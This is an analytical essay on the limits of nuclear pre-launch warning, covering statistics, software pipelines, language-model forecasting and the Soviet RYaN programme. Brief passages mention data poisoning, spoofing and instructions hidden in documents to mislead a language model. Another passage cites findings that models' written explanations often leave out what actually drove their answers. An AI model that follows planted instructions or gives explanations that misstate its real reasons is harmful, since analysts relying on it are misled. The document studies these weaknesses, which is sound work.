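A low false-alarm rate cannot make up for an unknown sensitivity. Suppose satellites have seen a certain kind of convoy near a missile base only twice in ten years. If such convoys would be just as rare before an attack, the likelihood ratio is one and seeing a convoy is no evidence that an attack is coming. Peacetime records supply only the denominator of that ratio, which is how often the convoys appear when no attack is coming.

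### False alarms in quiet years and in crises

Developers can measure the false-alarm rate in ordinary times by running a tool on old records and counting the alarms. If it raises none in 3,000 days (about eight years), the rule of three puts the rate below 0.1 per cent a day. This estimate is useful but a little optimistic because the days are not independent. A three-week exercise may trigger an alarm every day or none at all, so it is closer to one test than to 21.

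A very low false-alarm rate is much harder to demonstrate. If half of a tool's alarms in ordinary times are to be right, the earlier illustrative figures allow it only about one false alarm in three centuries. Showing a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence would take more than 800 years of records without an alarm.

There have been too few crises to test the indicators. *Historical Case Study* compares the number of nuclear uses and close calls to the number of space shuttle flights and crashes, and warns that standard statistical methods are sharply limited with so little data. It recommends studying individual cases closely but cautions that this is not a panacea. By the calculation used above for attacks, a tool that raised no alarm in five past crises could still raise one in up to 45 per cent of future crises, and even that assumes future crises will resemble past ones. The 1962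 crisis concerned Soviet missiles in Cuba, near the US coast, whereas the 2022 nuclear scare arose from a land war between Russia and Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons. It is hard to say what a false alarm in the first would imply about the second.

Past crises are also not an independent test, because the people who write the indicators already know about them. They have read about the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, for example, and will naturally avoid a list that would have raised a false alarm then. A tool's success on cases its designers had in mind is therefore not evidence that it would work in a new crisis.

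### The American estimates of autumn 2022

In late September 2022, seven months after Russia invaded Ukraine, American officials received an intelligence assessment that Russia might well use a nuclear weapon there. ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, which draws on a book by the journalist Bob Woodward, reports that the estimated chance had risen from 5 per cent to 10 per cent and then to 50 per cent. The 50 per cent estimate applied if Ukrainian forces surrounded 30,000 Russian troops in the city of Kherson. The New York Times' *Biden’s Armageddon Moment* also reports a CIA estimate of 50 per cent or more, but says it applied if Ukrainian forces broke through the Russian lines and looked as if they might retake Crimea.

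These estimates concerned nuclear use in general, and the fear was that a small battlefield weapon would be used to avoid a defeat, not that one nuclear power would preemptively attack another. They are still a rare public example of a government putting a number on such a risk, and they show how hard it is to judge the accuracy of such an estimate from the outcome.

Neither condition was met, because Russia withdrew its troops from Kherson in November and Ukraine did not advance on Crimea. A forecast of what would happen after an encirclement cannot be tested if no encirclement occurs. That autumn Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, put the unconditional chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year at 16 per cent. This could be consistent with the CIA's forecast. If the chance of encirclement was one in four, and the chance of nuclear use was 50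 per cent after an encirclement and 5 per cent otherwise, the overall chance was also about 16 per cent.

The year passed without nuclear use, an outcome to which Samotsvety had given a probability of 84 per cent. A sceptic who had put the risk at 1 per cent would have given the same outcome 99 per cent, so the result favours the sceptic by a factor of only about 1.2. It would take a long run of such forecasts to tell who was better calibrated, and none exists.

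The indicators also conflicted. American intelligence had picked up Russian conversations about nuclear use. The New York Times reports that some involved the units that would move the weapons, and that in one a very senior commander discussed the logistics of a detonation on the battlefield. In October Russia's defence minister called several Western governments to claim that Ukraine might use a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. American officials feared that this was a pretext. But an official told Sciutto (*US prepared ‘rigorously’ for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine*) that the United States never saw Russia's nuclear forces take the steps it would have expected before a nuclear attack. The same official acknowledged that it might have missed preparations to fire one or a few very small weapons, because Russia could have moved them quietly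 and fired them from ordinary launchers already at the front.

Russian officials' statements suggested danger, but Russian forces' actions did not. The fact that no nuclear weapon was detonated does not show which kind of sign an analyst should trust next time.

### Crises that may have hidden a plan

To calculate a false-alarm rate, someone has to label each past crisis as one with attack preparations or one without. A peaceful ending doesn't prove that there were no preparations, because a leader may have prepared an attack and then decided against it.

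Autumn 2022 shows how hard the labelling is even with good intelligence. *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says* (Bugos, 2022) describes American officials who had the same analysis and disagreed about its meaning. Some took the Russian conversations as a sign that Russia was genuinely considering nuclear use. One of Sciutto's sources said that "lower levels of the Russian system" were discussing it. That sounds less serious than the New York Times account, which involved a senior commander. The two accounts may describe different conversations. More than three years later, *What We Know And What We Don’t Know About The Fall Crisis* (Kühn, 2026) was still sorting what is established from what is contested.

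With so few crises, changing the label on one can greatly change a tool's score. Suppose a tool raised an alarm in two crises out of five. If none of the five involved real preparations for an attack, its false-alarm rate is two in five, or 40 per cent. If one of the two alarms was justified, the rate falls to one in four, or 25 per cent, and the tool has caught the only real case. If the real preparations took place in one of the three crises without an alarm, the rate is two in four, or 50 per cent, and the tool has missed the only real case. These three versions differ only in what a few people were planning. Archives may settle some of the labels, but usually decades later, and some countries keep their archives shut.

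### Warnings that erase their own proof

A warning is meant to help a government prevent an attack. If the government acts on it and succeeds, the warning looks like a false alarm because no attack follows.

In autumn 2022, President Biden sent Putin a message about the "catastrophic consequences" of nuclear use. The American secretaries of state and defence and the country's top general all spoke to their Russian counterparts, and the director of the CIA met the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service in Turkey. Washington also asked China and India to press Moscow. Officials told Sciutto that this outreach, and the public statements of the Chinese and Indian leaders, helped to avert a crisis. One of them added, "I can't demonstrate this positively". He couldn't have, because Russia would also have refrained if Putin had never meant to use a nuclear weapon. *The Fall Crisis of 2022*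 (Kühn, 2025) compared the main theories of why states refrain from using nuclear weapons and concluded that, without verifiable evidence, each of them can explain Russia's restraint to some degree. Kühn thinks that deterrence and the taboo against nuclear use stand out, but he bases this on their plausibility.

When governments prevent attacks by acting on a tool's warnings, the tool can look much less accurate than it is. Suppose there are ten real plans to attack. The tool catches nine, and governments act on the warnings and stop eight of those nine. Two attacks then take place, one with a warning and one without. A historian who looked only at the attacks that took place would put the tool's sensitivity at 50 per cent instead of 90 per cent, and would count the eight prevented attacks as false alarms. If governments stopped every attack that the tool caught, its record would consist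 of missed attacks and apparent false alarms.

Historians can often see the reasons to expect a war but not what was done to prevent it. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* argues that threats tend to be public while efforts to calm a crisis tend to be private.

Acting on a warning can also make a false alarm look correct. A government that believes a warning may put its forces on alert, and the adversary may take this as preparation for a strike and attack in response. The warning would then be recorded as a success, although the adversary had no plan to attack when the tool raised the alarm. Medical researchers deal with similar problems by withholding a treatment from some patients at random, but no government would agree to ignore randomly chosen warnings of nuclear attack.

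### Old patterns expire

Even a long record of attacks would lose its value as weapons and policies changed. Tegmark notes that submarine-launched missiles can now destroy most missile silos within 7 to 13 minutes, depending on the trajectory. Indicators from the age of bombers would have focused on aircraft and airfields. An attacker who relied on submarines already on patrol might show few of those signs.

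A country's nuclear policy can change faster than its weapons. In September 2024 Putin announced that Russia would treat a conventional attack by any country with the support of a nuclear power as a joint attack. ABC News reports that this appeared to lower the threshold for nuclear use considerably. The announcement may have been a bluff to discourage Western governments from letting Ukraine fire long-range weapons into Russia. If Putin meant it, a strike that Russia would have tolerated in 2022 could now be a reason for nuclear use, and an analyst who relied on Russia's past restraint would underestimate the danger. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) points to other changes, including the expansion of China's nuclear arsenal and signs that some countries are reconsidering their commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. A new nuclear state would have no record of nuclear crises.

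If analysts kept only the last ten years of data, they would have about 3,650 days from which to estimate how often false alarms occur in peacetime, but very few crises. Keeping the older data would add crises, but ones unlike those the indicators would face today. Horowitz and colleagues described a related problem with software in 2019, writing that hand-written rules often work poorly in novel situations.

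An indicator of nuclear attack could lose its value without producing any visible error. If an adversary stopped using a certain kind of convoy in its attack plans, a tool that checks for the convoy would still detect none, just as it did before the change. Most outdated software makes mistakes that people notice. When spammers change their habits, for example, more junk mail reaches the inbox, and somebody updates the filter.

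### What theory can and cannot replace

One objection is that people reason successfully about events that have never happened. An analyst does not need a record of past attacks to know that a bomber cannot deliver a warhead that is still in a depot, or that a launch order has to reach the crew. Other wars and simulations may also help. On this view, an analyst who understands the adversary's forces and doctrine can work out the signs of an attack without knowing how often each sign has preceded one.

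Such reasoning can still show which preparations a particular kind of attack would require, and so which signs are worth watching. It can also break a question without precedent into steps, some of which have precedents, as CNN recommends. For example, fighting between NATO and Russia would almost certainly come before a nuclear exchange between them, and there is plenty of history on how wars spread. Theory can also show that an indicator is weak. The Carnegie Endowment ran three workshops in 2024 on possible conflicts between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Participants thought of many reasons why an adversary might put its nuclear forces on alert, such as to protect them from attack, frighten its opponent, impress its own public, divide the United States from its allies, or practise. Because a nuclear alert can have so many other causes, it cannot have a very high likelihood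 ratio for a first strike.

Theory doesn't supply the probabilities. The 36 workshop experts estimated the chance that various crises, each beginning with 25 deaths, would escalate step by step to a nuclear attack on an American state. For one scenario involving China, their highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of about 10^20. If that crisis happened once a second, the average time until an all-out nuclear war would be eleven seconds under the highest estimate and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe under the lowest. Estimates varied as much within the groups of nuclear specialists and professional forecasters as between them, and were unrelated to expertise.

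Part of the spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Five steps with a 10 per cent chance each give 1 in 100,000, while five with a 1 per cent chance each give 1 in 10 billion. People who disagree by a factor of ten about each step therefore disagree by a factor of 100,000 about the result. Breaking the question into steps shows more clearly where they disagree but does not settle who is right about the steps that have no precedent. The participants were also confident about the route to war. On average, their figures implied a 70 to 75 per cent chance that an all-out war would follow the single path each thought most likely, yet they named at least five different paths for every scenario.

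Supporters of Bayesian methods reply that probabilities do not have to be frequencies. In a dispute that Brookings recounts, Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, argued that nuclear strikes are too rare for anyone to calculate a meaningful probability. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute answered that this is a problem only for methods based on counting past events, and that one can instead start from a subjective estimate and revise it as evidence comes in. According to Brookings, this helps a person keep his own estimates in order but gives no way to choose between two people who start from different estimates. The peaceful end of the Cuban crisis, for example, did not settle the disagreement between President Kennedy, who put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and one in two, and his national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, who put them at one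 in a hundred.

Baum is right that a subjective probability can be a reasonable basis for action, and governments have to act on something. But a warning tool's sensitivity is itself one of the starting estimates, and there has been no evidence to revise it. A tool built on theory will reproduce its designers' assumptions, perhaps in a more consistent form.

Theory is also weakest where it is incomplete. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) states that a reliable risk analysis must include a realistic and in principle complete description of how the bad outcome could come about. Cold War analysts did not have one. Scouras, who edited a study of how to assess the risk of nuclear war, writes that leaders and analysts were preoccupied with large, intentional attacks. Historical evidence released years later shows that the most likely paths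 to nuclear use were quite different, and it includes a considerable number of accidents, misunderstandings and close calls. Although those analysts knew the weapons and the doctrine well, they learned which paths they had underrated only from these records.

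## How software turns observations into a warning

Without a record of past attacks, any tool that judges whether another state is preparing to strike has to rely on somebody's guess. The guess enters at a different place in hand-written rules, weighted scores, programs that learn from past data, and language models.

### From the satellite to the analyst's screen

Data usually pass through seven stages: sources, cleaning, features, a model, a score, a threshold and a message. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) describes much the same chain for AI systems in general. Suppose the source is a satellite that photographs a missile base once a day. During cleaning, the program discards photographs spoiled by clouds and puts the rest into a common format. It then extracts features, which are numbers such as the count of launchers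 outside their shelters. The model combines this count with other features, such as the volume of radio traffic and the number of trucks at the warhead depot, into a single score. If the score passes a threshold, the program sends a message to an analyst, and the wording of the message can affect what the analyst does next.

Small choices at the early stages can distort the result. If the program records a cloudy day as a day with no launchers outside, a week of bad weather will look as if the launchers stayed inside. An engineer can find that mistake by looking at the photographs, but the score is much harder to check. A score of 0.7 means a 70 per cent chance of attack only if about 70 per cent of past cases with that score turned out to be real preparations, and there are no such cases.

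Somebody also has to choose the threshold. If the score were a true probability *p*, with *M* the cost of missing an attack and *F* the cost of a false alarm, a message would be worth sending whenever

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing an attack is a thousand times worse than disturbing an analyst for nothing, the tool should send an alert when the probability of an attack reaches about 0.1 per cent, and most alerts will be false even if the tool works perfectly. If the tool's score has not been checked against real outcomes, designers can still set the threshold by how many alerts the staff can handle in a day, but they cannot tell how many attacks it would miss.

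Research on ordinary wars gives a public example of the whole chain. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) describes a system that forecasts whether deaths in an armed conflict will exceed 130 per cent of their recent level over the next 14 days. The system combines 60 days of records from ACLED, a database of conflict events, with social and economic indicators. Two trained models each produce a score, another program extracts the main topics, and a language model receives all of this, including how far the two scores disagree. The researchers tested the system on 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, of which 21 per cent, or about 65, were real escalations. The same chain could take in data on missile bases, but there would be no escalations to test its forecasts against.

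### Rules that analysts write

A rule-based tool might notify the duty officer if more than three launchers have left the base and the depot is busy at night. It needs only the rules and live data. Each alert lists the conditions that triggered it, so an analyst can check within minutes whether they were actually met.

According to *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, nuclear command has used rule-based systems since the Cold War, and missile early-warning systems use them to identify a launch and its trajectory. The rules for detecting a launch describe a rocket's heat and flight path, which engineers have measured many times, but rules for pre-launch warning have to describe preparations that no one has ever observed.

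Without data on real attacks, the analysts who write the rules have to use their own judgement to choose the signs, the limits (such as three launchers rather than five) and how to combine them. Suppose that each of three signs appears before 80 per cent of attacks and on 1 per cent of other days, independently of the others. A rule that requires all three would catch 51 per cent of attacks and give a false alarm on one day in a million. A rule that requires any one of them would catch 99 per cent, with false alarms on about 3 per cent of days. Peacetime records can confirm the false-alarm figures, but the 80 per cent is a guess, so the designers don't know how many more attacks they would miss by requiring all three signs.

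When something happens that no rule covers, the tool raises no alert. Hruby and Miller use the term "brittle failure" for a system's sudden breakdown in conditions its makers did not plan for, and SIPRI adds that rules need continuous and extensive updates. An adversary who learned the rules could avoid triggering them or trigger them on purpose. Antivirus makers can update their signatures from each new virus, but a government would have no real attack to learn from until one happened.

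### Scores that count the same thing ten times

A weighted score gives each sign a number instead of a yes or no, then adds the numbers up. If each number is the logarithm of the sign's likelihood ratio, adding them is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. The software needs a ratio for every sign, and it produces an estimate that can rise and fall from day to day. No preemptive nuclear attack has ever happened, so the numerator of every ratio, which is the probability of seeing the sign if an attack is coming, is a guess.

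The multiplication also assumes that the signs are independent. Suppose a tool follows ten signs, each of which appears on 60 per cent of days with attack preparations and 20 per cent of days without, a likelihood ratio of 3. If all ten appear on the same day, the tool multiplies ten threes and gets 59,049. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the odds of attack preparations become about 0.59 to 1, a probability of 37 per cent. But if a single exercise caused all ten signs, they amount to one sign with a ratio of 3, so the probability is 3 in 100,000 and the tool has overstated it by a factor of more than 12,000.

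*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a paper on an unrelated subject, gives the example of two newspapers that rely on the same wire-service report. Together they are better evidence than two copies of one paper, but weaker than two independent reports. Most signs of military activity are probably linked in this partial way. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, quote a standard formula for such cases: *k* sources whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth

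*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Applied to the ten signs, it gives these results:

| Correlation between the signs | Worth in independent signs | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance of attack preparations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 59,049 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | about 320 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | about 7 | 0.007% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.003% |

The formula assumes normally distributed errors, so it is only a rough guide for signs that are either present or absent. Still, a correlation of 0.1, which a designer could easily overlook, reduces the 37 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

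Peacetime records can reveal part of the problem. If the ten signs were independent, all ten would appear together on an ordinary day about once in 27,000 years. If they appear together every autumn, the designers will know that the signs are linked and can treat them as a group. However, peacetime records cannot show how the signs would cluster during real preparations for an attack.

The same mistake can produce false reassurance. If only two of the ten signs appear, each of the eight missing signs has a ratio of one half (40 per cent divided by 80). The tool multiplies two ratios of three by eight ratios of one half and rates an attack as about 28 times less likely than before. But a single order to keep preparations secret could have suppressed all eight signs. An adversary could also exploit the error to raise the score, using one easily staged event to set off several signs at once.

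Accounting for the correlation between every pair of signs is hardly practical, because somebody would have to estimate or guess each one. Ten signs form 45 pairs, and the 292 indicators in the KGB's catalogue for RYaN form 42,486. A weighted score also doesn't show when a combination of signs has never occurred before, because it adds them up in the same way as any other combination.

### Programs that learn from records

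In supervised learning, developers give a program many past cases labeled with the right answer, and the program adjusts its numerical weights until its outputs match those answers, so nobody has to choose the weights by hand. It can then score new cases. The program needs examples of both answers, but every day since 1949 has the label "no preemptive nuclear attack". A program trained on those roughly 28,000 days would learn to give that answer every time, which would be correct for all of them but would make it miss any attack.

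*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) shows the same flaw in a milder setting. It tests forecasts of escalation in 22 countries, each of which had no escalation in most periods. A forecaster that always answers "no escalation" is therefore right more often than wrong in every country, but it scores zero on F1, a measure that combines the share of escalations caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

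A shortage of examples also limits the forecasting of ordinary conflicts. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, found that most conflict datasets contain dozens or hundreds of cases, whereas developers would ideally have tens of thousands. They contrast this with weather forecasting, in which even a rare cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms that meteorologists know well. It is unclear whether a nuclear first strike is a similar extension of more familiar events. Developers can train the program on simulated attacks or other wars, though such evidence raises doubts, or on something that has often happened, such as mobile missiles leaving their garrisons. They can measure its performance on that last task, but an analyst still has to work out why the missiles left.

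A trained program also gives an answer for inputs unlike anything in its training, often without any sign that the answer may be unreliable. Adversaries can make this worse. Hruby and Miller distinguish between data poisoning, which corrupts the examples a program learns from, and spoofing, which alters a live input so that the program misclassifies it. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that spoofing had no known solution for the neural networks then in use, although training on deceptive examples helped somewhat. In pre-launch warning, the adversary has the unusual advantage of being able to influence the training data without breaking into anyone's computer, because the data are photographs of its own bases and recordings of its own radio transmissions.

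Anomaly detection needs no examples of preparations for an attack, only a long record of ordinary days at each site. It produces a list of unusual events. The lack of examples becomes a problem afterwards, when someone has to decide what an unusual event means.

The list will be long. Suppose a program monitors 5,000 activities, such as lorry traffic at each depot and the number of aircraft at each airfield, and flags each one on 0.1 per cent of ordinary days. It will raise an average of 5,000 × 0.001 = 5 flags a day by chance. If the activities vary independently, a day with no flags will come only about once in five months, and about two days a year will have twelve or more. But a snowstorm or a public holiday disturbs many sites together, so the worst days will have many more flags than this. To get down to one chance flag a year, the program would have to flag each activity only once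 in 5,000 years, and no record is long enough to show what level of activity is that rare.

These flags are reasons to investigate, not proof of an attack. Balakrishnan and colleagues expect them to be most useful in countries that analysts seldom watch, where a flag can prompt an agency to reassign staff. They also point out that analysts often don't know what to do with an anomaly, especially when it contradicts what they already believe.

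An anomaly detector is built to find new conditions, so it cannot miss them in the way a rule can. However, it treats every novelty alike, so even a new camera on its own satellite can trigger a flag. Developers can reduce these flags by retraining the program on recent data, but then an adversary who repeats a suspicious movement often enough can cause the program to classify it as normal.

### Language models that write assessments

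A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce more text. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) explains that users can give it intelligence tasks in plain language without first collecting labelled examples. An analyst could hand one a hundred reports and ask how likely it is that a certain country is preparing a first strike, and it would produce a readable assessment with a probability and reasons. So people can build such a tool even though there are no past attacks to learn from, but it is also harder to see where that lack of data matters. The training text includes military doctrine, histories of crises, pundits' speculation and novels about nuclear war, but no record of real preparations for a preemptive nuclear attack.

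These models can reason sensibly about an approaching war. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, gave several of them news articles from before the American and Israeli strikes on Iran of 28 February 2026, which happened after the models' training data ended. Given 158 articles available on 27 February, most of the models treated the American military build-up as a move towards open war. When asked separately whether the United States might prefer sanctions or diplomacy, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave considerable weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them much less. The assessment depended on which model the researchers used and how they phrased the question. The build-up was also widely reported, so the exercise tested how models interpret public signs of war, not whether they can find hidden ones.

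Li and colleagues kept multiple articles about the same event because a real forecaster would receive them too. A language model given such articles may count the same evidence more than once. Shao and colleagues tested for this error with invented cases whose correct probabilities they could calculate. Each case had two sources, and each source issued three reports, each of which was right 65 per cent of the time. The researchers varied how much the three reports shared the same errors. When the prompt gave exact figures for this overlap, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, did much worse. When the three reports were copies of one another, it still gave them nearly the weight of three independent reports. Starting from even odds, that would produce a probability of about 86 per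 cent when the correct answer is 65 per cent.

Intelligence reports rarely include exact figures for how far their sources depend on one another. A smaller, exploratory test described the dependence only in words. Opus 5.5 then matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 when they had the figures. Part of this gap is unavoidable because the exact answer used information that the models did not have. An instruction to count each source only once does not solve the problem. It improved Haiku's answers when the reports were copies, but it worsened the two stronger models' answers when the reports were independent, because those models had been weighing them correctly.

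#### Whether the probabilities mean anything

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the right cases than to the wrong ones. The difference matters for rare events because a model that output "1 in 100,000" every day could be perfectly calibrated and give no warning.

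Most research on calibration has tested models' stated confidence in answers that someone can check. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a 2024 study found that this confidence mostly fell between 80 and 100 per cent, usually in multiples of five, and work from 2026 still finds overconfidence. When models list several possible answers with a probability for each, the total often exceeds 100 per cent. *Position* (2026) reports that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good answers. These results do not apply directly to forecasts of attack, but rounding would be damaging there. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, a model that rounds up to 5 per cent overstates it by a factor of 5,000, and one that rounds down to zero rules an attack out.

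A language model's stated confidence may be unreliable partly because of how the model learns. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they express it. The paper also cites evidence that a model assesses itself less accurately when its inputs differ from its training data, as they surely would before a first nuclear strike. The model will still usually produce a figure if someone asks for one. A forecasting prompt in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) requires a probability "UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES" and instructs the model to use the base rate if it cannot answer. That is reasonable for elections or sports, but the base rate for a preemptive nuclear attack is unknown.

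A similar problem arises when software reads analysts' reports, which often use terms such as "unlikely" and "probable". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models attach higher probabilities to such expressions than people do. Neither using a larger model nor asking for an explanation reliably helped. A model summarising fifty reports that each call an attack unlikely might therefore give the attack a higher probability than the writers intended.

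Developers can correct poor calibration by comparing a model's past probabilities with what happened and adjusting the new ones. This works when there are many outcomes to compare. To show that events rated at 1 in 100,000 are that rare, a tester would need about 300,000 such forecasts without a single event, by the same rule of three that applies to years without nuclear war. A good record on elections and border clashes would be some evidence of general skill, but little evidence that the model's very low probabilities are accurate.

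#### Whether the reasons are the real reasons

A model's written explanation gives an analyst an argument to follow and judge, but it is also generated text and may leave out what determined the answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and, if the answer changes, checking whether the explanation mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time. Reasoning models still seem to do better than other models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three of them gave substantially more faithful explanations, though it used only one kind of hint.

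Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a more worrying gap between how models judge an answer and how they use it. They ran more than ten million trials on twelve models, supplying proposed answers and asking the models either to check them or to solve the problem. In one set of logic problems, models that correctly rejected a wrong answer when checking it still adopted it 93 to 100 per cent of the time when solving. The claimed source of an answer also changed how much weight the models gave it. When the researchers altered a model's answer by intervening in its internal computation, its stated verdict on the evidence could change afterwards to fit the new answer.

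When one program's score becomes a language model's input, the language model may repeat the program's error. If a faulty classifier reports a 60 per cent chance of attack, for example, the language model may adopt the figure and supply plausible reasons for it. The analyst can check the facts in the explanation, but it is more informative to remove the classifier's score, or a particular report, and run the model again. If removing a supposedly decisive report barely changes the probability, that report did not determine the estimate.

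An adversary could mislead a language model by planting reports, placing the same false story in several outlets, or hiding instructions to the model in documents. A model that gives extra weight to a claimed official source is easier to deceive unless another part of the system verifies where the text came from. Long documents are also difficult for models. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) found that the models it tested did poorly on 350 real reports averaging about 3,000 words, although earlier tests on sentences and short paragraphs had given promising results. Newer models handle long documents better, but a test on short, tidy passages is still a poor guide to how a model would perform on a night's worth of intelligence traffic.

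### The case for using them

Human analysts also have serious limits. Balakrishnan and colleagues list lack of time, attachment to existing ideas, and not knowing that some sources exist. Analysts also have too much to read. Li and colleagues' collection of news on the Iran crisis reached 1,787 articles and about 889,000 words in five weeks. One person reading 250 words a minute would need almost 60 hours to get through it, while a language model can process it in a small fraction of that time. The classified material on a nuclear crisis would be far larger.

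Software can also check a depot every ten minutes, day and night, for years without a lapse in attention. Balakrishnan and colleagues think even slightly earlier notice is valuable because it can decide whether a government acts in advance or merely reacts. They found no AI system in 2025 that could consistently predict geopolitical crises with high accuracy, and they recommend that analysts treat the output as one data point and not as finished intelligence. That is enough for most of what these tools can do. An analyst who learns of an unusual convoy six hours sooner has six more hours to investigate it, whether or not it turns out to be a threat.

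Machine learning may also find signs that people miss. Hruby and Miller give the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat leading players at the board game Go with moves never seen in human play. They warn that such methods can also connect things that have no causal relation. AlphaGo could play against itself millions of times to find out which unusual moves worked. A program that found an equally unusual pattern in Russian or Chinese military traffic might have discovered a better indicator of attack than any known before, or only an effect of the spring leave schedule. Its users could compare the pattern with the leave schedule, but they could not test it against repeated attacks.

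## RYaN, the Soviet attempt to detect a first strike in preparation

RYaN, a Soviet programme of the 1980s, has left more public records than any other attempt at pre-launch warning. It had a catalogue of indicators, several hundred staff, intelligence officers in embassies across the West, and a computer model that produced a monthly score for Soviet leaders. The name comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", and American documents add a V for "surprise". Most of the Soviet files are still secret, so historians rely on a KGB officer who spied for Britain, surviving papers of the East German secret police, and a 1990 American review. These sources differ on when RYaN began to work and how seriously Soviet leaders took it.

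### How it began

The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed the computer model in the mid-1970s, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was released with redactions. The board read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews to find out how much Soviet leaders had feared an attack. According to Schaefer and colleagues, a KGB research institute began work in 1979 on ways to get early warning of a Western first strike. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, argues that this project started as a trial of computers in intelligence analysis.

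The search for signs abroad came later. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a closed conference of its officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB and the GRU, the military intelligence service, would watch for it together.

The Soviet Union had reasons to fear a surprise attack. Its doctrine was that a nuclear war would grow out of a crisis, and its forces needed several days to reach full readiness. According to the advisory board, the Soviet air force kept no bombers on runway alert, and only 15 to 18 per cent of the missile submarines were on patrol or on their way there. Radars gave about 13 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles, and new radars and satellites raised that to about 30 minutes. In late 1983, however, NATO began to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners calculated that these would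 give Moscow about 8 minutes' warning. They thought the missile had a range of 2,500 kilometres, but its real range was 1,800, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites.

In *A Cold War Conundrum*, Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, suggests another cause. From February 1981, American ships and aircraft probed Soviet borders at irregular intervals, partly to keep the Soviets uncertain. That August and September, a fleet of 83 allied ships passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain without the Soviet navy detecting it. Fischer thinks Moscow used human spies in RYaN to make up for such gaps in its radar and satellite coverage. His evidence is mostly that the timing fits.

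Andropov gave a special KGB institute until November 1981 to define the task and send out the first requirements. Its staff asked for more time but did not get it, and some officers in the field thought the result was poorly conceived. On 17 February 1983, headquarters told its residencies, the KGB stations in Soviet embassies, that the task had become especially urgent. The residencies now had to report every two weeks even if they had seen nothing, which the KGB had never asked of them before.

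Headquarters also estimated that 7 to 10 days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the attack itself. A regular report, sent every two weeks, would have had only a 50 to 71 per cent chance of falling within that period, so a timely warning would often have depended on an urgent cable between reports.

### The catalogue

The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) survives in a copy that East German intelligence circulated that August. It groups the signs into five areas: political, military, intelligence services, civil defence and economic. Many entries describe things a person could see from a Washington street or read in a newspaper, and most of those have everyday causes.

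| Entry in the catalogue | An ordinary event that would produce it |
|---|---|
| "Parking of a large number of vehicles used by official people" at the White House | Budget talks or a foreign leader's visit |
| "Surprise cancellations of travel, speeches, and meetings" | Flu, a snowstorm or a close vote in Congress |
| "Arrival of former US Presidents in Washington" | A state funeral |
| "Leave restrictions or leave bans for personnel" | An exercise or an inspection |
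| "Conducting a mass campaign to donate blood" | A shortage over the summer holidays |
| "Mass slaughter of livestock and storage of meat for a long period" | A drought that makes feed expensive |

A hostage crisis abroad would produce several signs at once. Most members of the National Security Council would be in Washington, and their cars would fill the White House car park. Some officials would cancel trips, others would leave dinners early, and their staff would work on Sunday. The catalogue lists each of these separately, so an officer who simply counted entries would count one event five times. The same double counting can inflate a weighted score.

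The list of signs also made innocent explanations hard to accept. It included the closing of the largest museums, "maybe under the pretext of repair work", and the keeping of troops in garrisons or training areas "under the pretext to conduct exercises". An officer who saw repairs under way at a closed museum would therefore have taken them as confirming the sign. Heavier traffic on certain military communication systems counted as a sign, but so did an order to keep traffic to a minimum.

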